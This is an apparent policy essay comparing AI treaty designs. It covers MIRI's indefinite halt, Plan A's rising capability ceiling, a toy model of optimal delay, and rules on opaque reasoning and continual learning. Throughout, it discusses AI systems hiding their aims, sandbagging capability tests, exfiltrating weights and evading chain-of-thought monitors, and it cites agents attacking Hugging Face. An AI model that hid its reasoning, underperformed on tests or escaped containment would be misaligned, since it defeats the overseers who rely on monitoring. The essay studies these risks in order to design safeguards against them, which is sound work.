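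R Street Institute also draws a lesson from how the naval treaty ended. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other navies had spent years planning around limits their rival no longer accepted. Any arms agreement carries this risk. It may be less severe for a compute cap, because a country that still had its chips could start a large training run much sooner than it could build a battleship. But the country would have lost years of experience with large models.

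R Street's argument does rule out using compute as the only measure. *Beyond Training* takes the more defensible position that thresholds remain useful for a first screening of potentially powerful models. In a treaty, the size of a planned run could determine whether a developer needs permission and how often it must test checkpoints, while the test results determine whether it may continue. The treaty would then ban a run outright for its size only if it were so large that a dangerous model might emerge between two tests. Inspectors would also have to test some models below the screening threshold, especially those distilled from stronger ones.

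## Where to set the ceiling and how fast to raise it

Compute limits and capability tests can hold AI capabilities at a chosen level, but the two governments would have to choose that level and agree when to raise it. MIRI would keep new models below the best existing ones until researchers have solved alignment. Plan A would raise the ceiling to the level of top human experts and keep it there for several years. A more modest design would delay the most capable systems by a year or two.

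### MIRI's halt

MIRI's halt has no end date. It would last until alignment research had a long record of success, experts agreed on the methods, misuse was under control and development took place in a globally monitored project.

Deciding whether these conditions hold would take judgement as well as measurement. Requiring expert agreement could give a few sceptics a veto, unless the governments define how much agreement is enough. A good track record could also mislead, because researchers limited to weak models might solve every problem those models present without learning whether their methods work on stronger ones.

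Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They don't claim that the halt must last for decades, and governments could shorten it if alignment proved easier than feared. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments would also need time to deal with problems that even well-aligned AI could cause, such as mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power.

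### Plan A's rising ceiling

*AI 2040* describes the two governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Its premise differs from MIRI's. According to Axios, it assumes that people cannot prevent superintelligence and can only slow it down until the world is ready.

In the scenario that Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. While each side inspects the other's data centres, companies stop all new training but keep running existing models. Research resumes in 2030, almost entirely in public.

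From then on, both governments raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. Companies still train and sell their own models, but only in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use them. Since methods are public and nobody may exceed the ceiling, companies that had fallen behind catch up. The plan is meant to do this, because it prevents any one company or country from gaining overwhelming power. But the United States also gives up its lead, while China, which is behind, catches up but cannot pull ahead.

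The governments raise the ceiling mainly by allowing larger training runs rather than by encouraging better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has spread.

In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment under guard. Around 2040, if the work has succeeded, governments give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy. The systems then begin to advance carefully to superintelligence.

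Despite these dates, the plan's later steps depend on evidence. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the stop can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander adds that if the aligned systems needed until 2100 to be sure, people should let them wait. So the main disagreement between MIRI and Plan A is about how capable AI should become before alignment is solved.

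A treaty could set both the earliest date for each rise in the ceiling and the safety evidence required by then. Companies could plan around the dates, and if the evidence wasn't ready, the rise would automatically be postponed.

### A delay of a year or two

Anthropic's Amodei argued for slower progress in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A delay along these lines of perhaps a year or two would give developers time to improve testing and security, but probably not to complete the science of alignment.

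The AI Futures Project has proposed domestic rules that could produce such a delay. Hamamoto reports that one rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, so a new model could not help build its successor until nine months after its training ended. Another would reserve about 70 per cent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety work done in public, leaving 5 per cent for everything else.

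A year matters more than it sounds, because a race could be very short. In the scenario's unrestrained race, only about a year separates AI that can automate coding from superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates the chance of a takeover in that race at 75 per cent. His estimate falls to 55 per cent if domestic regulation stretches the year to 18 months, and to 28 per cent under Plan A, which stretches it to about six years. These are one person's rough guesses, and he says he has little confidence in the exact numbers.

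His co-authors recommended the same ten-year plan, but they differ greatly on how much risk of takeover would remain after a delay of only a few months. According to Hamamoto, Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 per cent, while Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 per cent.

### The case against going fast

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough, because the worst failures may stay hidden. OpenAI had an obvious failure to investigate after the attack on Hugging Face, but developers would not have one if a system hid its aims until it was too late.

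He also expects delays to accumulate, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures also take time, for instance if a safer method needs a longer training run. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if people did all the research without AI help.

A fast transition would also leave little time to react. In the scenario's race, AI makes AI software research five times as fast as today in early 2030 and 10,000 times as fast a year later. At the higher speed, a week's delay in responding to a warning would allow nearly two centuries of research at today's pace. Nobody has observed a speed-up on that scale, and it may be impossible, but a much smaller one would still overwhelm inspectors who need weeks for each test.

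These arguments are weaker if misaligned systems reveal their misalignment early. Developers could then correct each generation before building the next, and faster progress would also bring faster correction. But developers would expect to see a run of well-behaved models both if alignment is easy and if the models are good at hiding their aims.

### The case against going slowly

Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. He cites New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. He says the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme "barely made it two years".

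These precedents support a less definite conclusion than he draws. As he acknowledges, New START and the original START treaty together held for decades, longer than Plan A would need. The Iran deal broke down when the United States withdrew under a new president, and Plan A would face the same danger because it would have to survive at least two American presidential elections after the signing.

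A late collapse of the deal could also be worse than an early one. Kokotajlo warns that the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal, and so run much faster. This is a bigger problem for Plan A than for a halt that also limits chip production, because Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips in use by 2034. Plan A calls for destroying the computing power built after the deal if the deal fails. Its safety would depend on a mechanism that has to work during a crisis between two hostile governments.

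Hidden projects are another reason not to wait too long. Alexander reports the team's estimate that a secret project using the few chips inspectors had missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Supporters of a halt can reply that Plan A would help such a project by publishing nearly all research, which a halt would restrict along with training. But the legal projects under Plan A would keep advancing with far more chips than the secret one. Under a halt, a secret project would only have to overtake legal projects that had stopped advancing.

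Hardware and algorithms also improve. Once the equipment in a university laboratory can train a dangerous model, neither government can be sure that the other isn't hiding one. MIRI's draft would slow this improvement by restricting research on algorithms and chips. Alexander agrees that easy measures could help, but he fears that stopping it completely would take authoritarian controls or a general slowdown in economic progress.

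Waiting also leaves the world exposed to dangers that better AI might reduce. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). However, stronger AI could help someone design a pathogen, so raising the ceiling would not reduce all of these dangers.

A halt would hold back medicine and the economy, but people could keep using existing models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

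Plan A calls the halt "Plan S" and, as Hamamoto reports, accepts that it might be the better proposal, partly because a halt's simpler rules would be harder for regulators to get wrong. Plan A still favors its own approach because a halt would probably collapse within about a decade, after a period in which alignment researchers had only weaker models to study.

### Whether AI that could solve alignment would be safe to use

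Plan A depends on AI systems doing most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, and thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years if they were honest. Many supporters of a halt doubt that such systems would be safe. A system able to solve the hardest parts of alignment would have to understand deception and AI training very well, which would also help it deceive its supervisors. People would also have to trust its research before they had a reliable way to make the system trustworthy.

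The plan works only if AI becomes useful enough for this research before it becomes too dangerous to contain. Its safeguards are meant to widen the gap between those two points. Alexander describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the researchers do and report anything suspicious to people. Testers would also deliberately train some misaligned models and measure how well they could manipulate people or hack computers. Alexander accepts that these precautions could not contain a superintelligence.

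The precautions guard better against an AI escaping than against it giving bad advice. A contained system could do honest work on many small problems and still hide a flaw in the method for training its successor. People could catch such a flaw most easily where they can check a result without trusting the AI, as with a mathematical proof or a repeatable experiment. For that reason, Plan A's best outcome is a new kind of AI that researchers can prove things about. In Anthropic's safety project, models greatly outperformed two researchers, but they had a measure of improvement to aim at. Much of alignment has no such measure, so their success is weaker evidence that AI could be trusted with the rest of it.

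A halt avoids this problem by leaving the work to people, but then it might have to last much longer than a decade. All the risks of waiting would grow in the meantime.

### Why human-expert level is hard to define

Plan A's stop requires a definition of expert-level AI, but AI abilities are uneven. *My AI Opinions*, another post on Alexander's blog, calls them "spiky". Astra, for example, excels at research-level mathematics and hacking, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

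In the scenario, the ceiling stops rising when AI equals or surpasses top experts in every field, so AI's weakest ability determines when the stop begins. Suppose AI reaches top-expert level in hacking in 2031, in AI research in 2033 and in running a laboratory in 2036. Under this rule, AI could keep getting better at hacking for five years after matching the best human hackers. A developer could also delay the stop by leaving its model bad at something harmless, such as judging poetry.

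If the ceiling instead stopped rising when any one ability reached expert level, AI progress would end in 2031, two years before AI could otherwise match the best alignment researchers. An average score would be no better, because a low score in laboratory work could offset a very high one in hacking. The most workable rule would set a separate limit for each dangerous skill and stop general AI progress when a model reached any one of those limits. This would mean losing some benefits, because useful and dangerous skills tend to improve together.

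A system could also pass the stopping point before it is tested. *My AI Opinions* notes that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. The post adds that progress near the top of human ability may be slower in other fields, because developers have plenty of human work to train models on but little that shows how to do better than people.

Even a precise definition would cover only what one copy of a model can do. A billion expert-level copies, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion person-years of work every year. No human institution has had anything like that capacity, so the ceiling would also have to limit the number of copies and their speed. Stopping at expert level would not prevent social upheaval. In the scenario, fewer than one in five Americans has a job by 2038.

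### A simple model of the best delay

A toy calculation shows how the arguments on both sides fit together. All its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 30 per cent risk of takeover, and that every five years of delay halves this risk. Each year of delay also adds a 1 per cent risk of some other disaster as bad as a takeover. After *n* years, the total risk in per cent is roughly

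30 × 2^(−*n*/5) + *n*.

With no delay, the total is 30 per cent. It falls to about 25 per cent after two years, 20 after five and 17.5 after ten, then rises to nearly 19 after fifteen and 22 after twenty. The best delay is a little over ten years, but a delay five years shorter or longer adds at most about 2.5 percentage points to the total. A two-year delay achieves about two-fifths of the possible reduction.

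If *R* is the starting risk, *H* the halving time in years and *c* the extra risk per year, the best delay is

*H* × log₂(*R* × ln 2 / (*H* × *c*)).

A negative result means that any delay does more harm than good. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best delay (years) | Total risk at that point (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| Starting risk 10% | 2.4 | 9.6 |
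| Starting risk 60% | 15.3 | 22.5 |
| Risk halves every 2 years | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Risk halves every 10 years | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| Risk halves every 20 years | 1.1 | 30.0 |
| Other risk 0.5% a year | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Other risk 2% a year | 5.3 | 25.0 |

If the starting risk is below about 7 per cent, the best delay is zero. Each doubling of the starting risk above that level adds five years to the best delay. The best delay is longest when the halving time is moderate. If research reduces the risk quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it does so very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the other dangers. With the original starting risk and annual risk from other dangers, no halving time would justify a delay of more than about 11 years.

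Published estimates of the starting risk vary too much to settle the matter. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent with a ten-year international slowdown and 75 per cent with almost no effort on safety. Lifland's figures for an unrestrained race and for Plan A would imply that the risk halves with about every three and a half years of extra time. But Plan A would also provide 5,000 times as many researcher-years of safety work, so the extra time cannot explain the whole reduction.

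The best delay is shorter if the treaty might collapse. If the treaty has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, and failure restarts the race at the original 30 per cent risk, the best delay falls from ten years to about five. Supporters of a halt could fairly object that the resumed race would be safer than the original because researchers would keep what they had learned. But the risk might exceed 30 per cent if a much larger stock of chips made the race faster.

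The model can also compare a halt with Plan A over ten years. Suppose that human researchers alone would halve the takeover risk every ten years, while expert-level AI systems, available after five years, would halve it every two years. A halt would then reduce the risk from 30 to 15 per cent, and Plan A would reduce it to about 4 per cent. On these numbers, Plan A is better unless using the expert-level systems adds more than about 11 percentage points of takeover risk.

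## Whether to allow new architectures

Capability tests and ceilings work only if people can find out what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some designs would make that harder at any level of capability, because the model would reason in a form nobody can read or would keep changing after it was tested. An agreement could therefore restrict a model's architecture, meaning how its parts are connected, how it reasons and whether it keeps learning while in use.

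### Opaque reasoning

Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). In one pass, it can take only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. For a problem that needs more steps, the model writes intermediate results and reads them back as part of its input. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a person or a monitoring program can read it.

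*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) uses the example of calculating how many days a man needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. A model that reasons in text writes that 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60, then answers 60. A model that reasons in its internal states writes only the answer.

The second model, the opaque one, also works in steps. At each step, an ordinary transformer's layers produce a long list of numbers. The transformer uses the list to choose one token and passes only that token back to the first layer. The opaque model passes back the whole list without choosing a token, and returns to writing words after a set number of these steps. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey at most 17 bits of information, whereas a list of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle hold nearly 33,000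 bits. Developers are interested in the method because it might let a model reason faster and keep track of more information.

Research models already reason in this way, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out. In December 2024, Hao and colleagues trained a model that feeds its final internal state back in as the next input. In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues described a model that sends the text through the same block of layers many times before choosing each token. If a model has 100 layers and runs 60 of them ten times, it can take 640 steps between one token and the next instead of 100. Such a model may still write out a chain of thought, but it needs to write down less of its reasoning.

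Press reports suggest that OpenAI's Astra has a looped design of this second kind, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Davies and Bearman say no leading model is known for certain to use opaque reasoning.

If a system plotting against its developers can manage a long plan only by writing it down, a monitor has a chance to read the plan before the system acts, which could reduce the risk of a takeover. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own safeguard, but its statement shows how much developers now depend on chain-of-thought monitoring.

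### How reliable readable reasoning is

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Developers taught models to reason in text to make them more capable, and this happened to make the models easier to oversee. The opportunity is fragile because a change made for other reasons could remove this benefit.

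Davies and Bearman, who wrote their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, break the safeguard into five conditions:

- the model has to write out its reasoning to do complex work
- people can read what it writes
- the text matches the computation that produced the answer
- a monitor that reads the text notices harmful plans
- that monitor does better than one that sees only the model's actions.

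The safeguard fails if any one of these conditions fails, and recent models have weakened several of them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It added that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought, which weakens the first condition. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it says the reasoning remains legible and informative.

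Two months before Astra's release, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all told METR that they did not use architectures that let a model think in "neuralese", a common name for opaque reasoning. Those answers came through the companies' lawyers and communications staff, and could not cover later models. Even if the answers were accurate, Astra's decline suggests that a model's reasoning can become less readable without a clean switch to a different kind of model. A rule based only on whether a company used neuralese might miss most of this decline in readability.

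Training can also make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of its intentions. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. Many companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on the chain of thought, but several have reported training on it by accident.

Even without such mistakes, the text is an incomplete record. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that written reasoning often helps a model but is often an imperfect report of how it reached its answer. Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write the reasons for it. Researchers can sometimes get the benefit of written reasoning by altering a model's internal state directly.

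#### An experiment on monitoring without text

Losing the text would matter less if opaque reasoning could be inspected in some other way. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on small models by trying to detect when a model had relied on a hint. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the model switched to the suggested answer, it had relied on the hint. A monitor then had to detect that reliance from the hinted run alone.

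Some monitors read text, while others were probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers. On arithmetic, a monitor that read the written steps did well, because the steps often didn't match the answer. A probe did about as well, and worked whether or not the model had reasoned in text. On common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, reading the text helped less. How easily a monitor could catch the model depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the model reasoned in words.

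That is encouraging for anyone who wants to allow opaque designs, but it falls far short of showing that probes could detect a takeover plot. The probes learned from labelled examples of one simple behaviour that the researchers had trained into the models, and nobody has labelled examples of real takeover plans. A probe finds only what its makers trained it to find, so it can miss something unexpected that a person reading a chain of thought might notice. Even for the simple behaviour, the monitors were less accurate on a new set of common-sense questions.

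#### What keeping the text would cost

The same experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by keeping reasoning readable. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without a hint. Both opaque designs learned from a version that wrote its steps out. The second also had a decoder, a component that learned to translate each internal step back into text.

| How the model reasons | Arithmetic (per cent) | Common-sense questions (per cent) |
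|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Writes out its steps | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Opaque | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Opaque, with a decoder | 56.1 | 64.4 |

The readable model was the most accurate at arithmetic, so a rule requiring text would not have reduced accuracy there. It would have made answers slower, because the opaque models used far fewer steps. On the common-sense questions, writing out the steps made the model slightly worse.

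These models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the balance may be different for larger models. Davies and Bearman expect that removing text as a bottleneck could bring significant gains in efficiency and capability. OpenAI's release of Astra also suggests that there are gains. OpenAI released it despite the criticism that its disclosure attracted, including from a US senator, and would have had little reason to do so if an equally good and more readable model had been available at the same cost.

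### Continual learning

Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends. The model can use what a customer has told it and keep notes, but every customer runs the same weights that testers examined. A model with continual learning would keep changing its weights, or some other lasting memory, as it worked. It could learn a company's procedures as a new employee does, which would make it much more useful.

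It would also undermine the safety case. Tests in March show what a model can do then, but by June that version might no longer exist. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns from the day's work every night. After 30 days there would have been 300,000 versions, and METR needs a week or two to evaluate one. A copy that works with a security team might become good at hacking. Another might learn to hide mistakes because its customer rewards it for doing so. The Shanghai laboratory found that a few per cent of flawed training examples can make a model dishonest in unrelated areas, which suggests that such changes could happen without anyone intending them.

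Compute limits would not reliably catch the change. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the definition would usually cover continual learning. But the draft leaves training runs below 10²² operations unmonitored. If a model with 100 billion parameters learns from 1.7 million tokens a day, each copy uses roughly 10¹⁸ operations daily and would take 27 years to reach that threshold. If the 10,000 copies pooled what they learned, their combined training would reach the threshold in one day and pass the draft's cap on further training in ten days. The treaty would have to specify whether to count the copies' operations separately or together.

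A model that has frozen weights but can keep notes raises a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example, Heron moved up a level partly because its engineers gave it software for keeping notes. But people can read notes written in plain language, and can delete them to return the system to its tested state. If the notes were stored as numbers that people couldn't interpret, the system would combine the drawbacks of continual learning and opaque reasoning.

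Developers could keep some of the benefit by having models learn in batches. A company might collect a month's experience, train one update, have it tested and give it to every customer. Companies already do something close to this when they release a new version. Customers would lose the overnight improvement and most of the personal tailoring, which may be the most valuable part.

### Designs that might lower the risk

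Architecture rules could also steer developers towards safer designs, the simplest of which is a system with a narrow purpose. A model that only predicts protein shapes or reads X-rays has no evident means of planning a takeover, however well it performs. Scher and colleagues would exempt such uses and encourage research on them. The line between narrow and general systems is clearest for those trained only on specialised data, since a medical adviser adapted from a general language model still has most of that model's other abilities.

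Plan A hopes for a more ambitious kind of system, one whose properties people can prove mathematically. Proof works well for precise claims, such as that a program will never send data to an address outside an approved list. Proving that a model will not deceive anyone is much harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of deception that covers every case. Over the next few years, people are more likely to prove limits on the software around a model than on the model's aims.

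Some designs are harder to classify. The decoder in the experiment was meant to make opaque reasoning translatable, and its translations let a trained monitor catch reliance on hints in arithmetic but not in the common-sense questions. A better decoder might one day give inspectors more reliable information than a chain of thought does now, so the agreement needs some way to tell when that has happened.

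### Four ways to write the rule

The parties could list forbidden designs, list permitted ones, require every model to have a certain property, or judge each new design when it appears.

| Form of rule | Who has to prove the case | A design nobody foresaw | Main cost | Likeliest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban list | Whoever wants a design banned | Legal until listed | Dangerous designs get a head start | Change the design slightly |
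| Permit list | The developer | Forbidden until listed | Useful and safer designs have to wait | Call a new method a version of an old one |
| Required property | The developer | Legal if it has the property | Some models become slower or dearer | Train the model to pass the test |
| Case-by-case approval | Depends on whether work stops during the review | Reviewed once someone notices it | Delay and uncertainty | Divide a large change into small ones |

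#### Ban lists

A list of banned architectures is easy to accept because it leaves most research alone, but it is hard to word well. A ban on feeding a model's final internal state back in as its next input would cover the design by Hao and colleagues but not a model that loops through its middle layers. Drafters could cover both by banning any design that takes more than a set number of sequential steps between readable tokens. Developers would find it hard to evade this rule by renaming a component. However, a model's layers would count toward the limit, so it would have to be well above what ordinary transformers use.

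#### MIRI's permit list

Scher and colleagues propose an "AI Technique Whitelist". Any training run above 10²² operations could use only listed techniques. The whitelist would cover architectures, training algorithms, ways of selecting and generating data, and methods of dividing work between chips. It would not cover techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so it might not restrict a frozen model with an opaque notebook. Before a run began, American and Chinese inspectors would check that its code used only listed techniques.

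The list is meant to keep out dangerous designs and to help detect research that MIRI's draft forbids, because a new method in someone's training code would be evidence of such research.

The draft leaves the list's contents to the agreement's technical body, and either government could veto an addition. It includes an emergency procedure for lowering a compute threshold, but not for removing a technique from the list if it turns out to be dangerous. This gap matters less because either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a run that used the technique, and the technical body could pause a whole class of runs.

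Much would depend on how broad the entries were. If an entry were simply "transformer", a company could argue that a transformer with loops is still a transformer. If the entries specified every detail, the technical body would have to approve thousands of harmless adjustments. The list would not cover small experiments in any case. The fine-tuning in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment probably took less than a thousandth of 10²² operations.

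#### Required properties

A rule of this kind would let developers use any design, provided that inspectors could still follow the model's reasoning. It is the best suited to designs that nobody has thought of yet, because it directly addresses the reason for worrying about architecture. But it is hard to define "reasoning that inspectors can follow" in a way that excludes models that only appear to meet the definition.

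Suppose testers plant 100 attempts at sabotage in a model's work. A monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 60, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 90. Now suppose that for the model's successor, the figures are 62 and 70. The successor may still reason in perfect English, so both models would pass a test of legibility, even though reading the reasoning catches only 8 extra attempts with the successor, compared with 30 before. A treaty should therefore require testers to measure how much sabotage monitors catch as well as how clear the reasoning looks.

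The agreement could also limit what a model can do when testers prevent it from writing its reasoning down. If the limit were tasks that take a person ten minutes, Astra would probably exceed it, since one estimate is that it can do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. Testers would not need to understand the architecture, but a model could pass the test by deliberately underperforming.

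Davies and Bearman make the weaker proposal that companies disclose measurements for each of their five conditions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had between them reported every measurement at least once, but none had reported them all. They leave the choice of test to the developer, so that methods can improve and companies have less scope to game a fixed one. Two rival governments would need to use the same tests, but they could revise them every year.

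Inspectors would also need the complete reasoning. *Beyond Training* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI showed outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Companies have a fair reason to withhold the full text, because competitors could train their own models on it, so inspectors' access would have to be confidential.

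#### Case-by-case approval

Plan A would rely mainly on companies publishing their research, so that others can object to a dangerous method. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that this would make drafting the rules precisely less important. If a company broke the spirit of a vague principle, informed outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could see it and say so. Today, experts have to decide in advance what to ask a company, and they may not know which questions matter.

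Publication might also lead to fewer new designs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan's argument that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them. A company would still benefit from being first to sell a product based on a new method. The reviewer also worries that governments might not be able to suppress secret projects, which would benefit from the published algorithms.

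Whether a company may continue while the governments discuss its method matters more than the openness. If it may, the objectors bear the burden of proof, as under a ban list; otherwise the company does. Plan A appears to let the company continue until the governments agree on a ban.

### The 2031 episode under each rule

*AI 2040* quotes a test case from Plan A's own scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning. With more investment, it might build a system that learns on the job from fairly little data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. The method would have huge economic value, but it would invalidate safety cases based on testing a model before its release, and it would help any secret project. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute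 reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

With a ban list, the outcome would depend on what the drafters had foreseen. They could list continual learning today because the idea is familiar. But if they defined it as changing a model's weights after release, the Chinese company could leave the weights alone and store what the system learned in a separate numerical memory. It could then legally expand the project while diplomats negotiated an amendment, and other companies could copy it.

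Under MIRI's permit list, the company could not use the method in a training run above 10²² operations until both governments had agreed to add it. The United States could block the method by withholding its consent. Beijing would have to make the case for it, and the presidents would have no emergency to settle, which is a real advantage when relations are tense. However, Washington could also refuse because a Chinese company was ahead, and Beijing would find that hard to prove. The list would not have covered the small runs that produced the early results, though a ban on the research itself might have.

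A rule that required only readable reasoning would not stop the project, because a model that learns on the job can have readable reasoning at every step and still differ from the version that testers examined. The treaty would need a second requirement, for example that no system in use may differ from a tested version by more than a stated amount. The company might meet this by having the model learn in monthly batches and testing each update. It would lose part of the economic value, and the governments would be arguing about whether a test is adequate, which is easier to settle than whether to ban an invention.

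Under case-by-case approval, events would unfold as they do in the scenario, which ends well because Xi backs down. If he had refused, no rule would have stopped the company, and the Americans would have had to either accept the method or risk the whole agreement. An automatic pause would be better because it would limit the company to small experiments until the review was over. The treaty would still need a procedure for reviews that end in disagreement.

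None of these rules would make the discovery secret again, because Plan A's transparency means the early results are public before any regulator has formed a view. An architecture rule would only control what companies do with those results in large data centres.

### Objections to architecture rules

The most serious objection is that such rules would preserve designs that nobody understands. Scher and colleagues themselves call the inner workings of present models "effectively opaque to human observers". A list of permitted methods drawn up now would consist almost entirely of the methods that produced these models. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that the safest way to build advanced AI might require a change of architecture. If so, the agreement would obstruct that change.

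Supporters of a long halt can reply that they want to prevent new powerful models of any design, so delaying a safer one matters little to them, and that the list can change once researchers have shown that a replacement is safer. This reply is less convincing if people can learn whether a design is safe only by building large versions of it. It also doesn't work for Plan A, under which models continue to improve for years, because models built on a frozen design would grow steadily more dangerous.

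It would be better to let developers add a new architecture to the approved list by showing that it is safe. A developer could train two models with similar abilities, one using an approved architecture and one using the new design. Testers would plant the same kinds of misbehaviour in both and compare how much of it monitors caught. If the new design did at least as well, the developer could repeat the comparison with ten times the compute, and so on up to full size. The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues is roughly what the first comparison would look like. Progress would be slow, and a design might behave well at every size but the last. Still, the process would put the burden of proof on the developer without shutting out safer designs.

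Others doubt that readable reasoning deserves protection. If the text is often an imperfect account of what a model is doing, a treaty built around it might create false confidence and draw money away from methods that examine the model's internals directly. This is a good reason not to treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety. But an imperfect safeguard is worth keeping until something better exists, and inspectors can use both methods, since a model that hides its plans from one may fail to hide them from the other.

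Architecture rules protect the evidence that testers use to enforce capability limits. Testers read a model's reasoning to see whether it cheated on a test or recognised one, and their scores apply only to the version they tested, so they rely on models being readable and stable. One could argue that governments need not care how a model works if it stays below the capability ceiling, but without architecture rules it would be harder to tell whether it does.

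Market pressure is another reason to have them. Davies and Bearman say that most American developers seem to value readable reasoning, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will do the same. They hope public disclosure will give developers that assurance, but concede that Astra's release suggests reputation alone may not be enough. A rule that bound both American and Chinese companies would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

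The most sensible combination would be to allow large training runs of general-purpose models only for designs on a permit list, and to add a design to the list only if it had the required properties. Narrow systems and small experiments could use other methods, subject to any limits the treaty put on research. For continual learning, the treaty could require that any copy be withdrawn from use once it had changed beyond what its tests covered.

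Astra would complicate this rule, as it would a limit on cyber skill. It would fail if the governments required the level of monitorability that OpenAI's earlier models had. If they required only Astra's level, they would accept the decline that has already happened and let Chinese companies match it. The temporary licences suggested for existing models would work here too, with every model trained afterwards held to the stricter level, though OpenAI's competitors would complain that it had gained from being the first to lower its standards.

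## Which research to allow when it improves both safety and capability

Rules on architecture would apply to large training runs, but developers find many new methods in much smaller experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An agreement that aims to slow the discovery of better methods therefore needs rules on research itself. Those rules are hard to write because much of the research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable.

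### Why the two overlap

Learning from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. The trained models were more truthful and less abusive, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach to create ChatGPT later that year. Safety researchers had helped develop the method, and it played a large part in starting the commercial race.

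Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal numbers produce its answers, can also lead to better designs. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it in the same way. By the end of that year, a Stanford-led team had used test tasks based on that finding to design a faster substitute for most of a transformer's attention layers.

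Research that warns of a safety risk can also show developers how to make AI more capable. One study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A regulator would see that as a reason for caution, but a company in a hurry might use teams anyway because their solutions are more effective.

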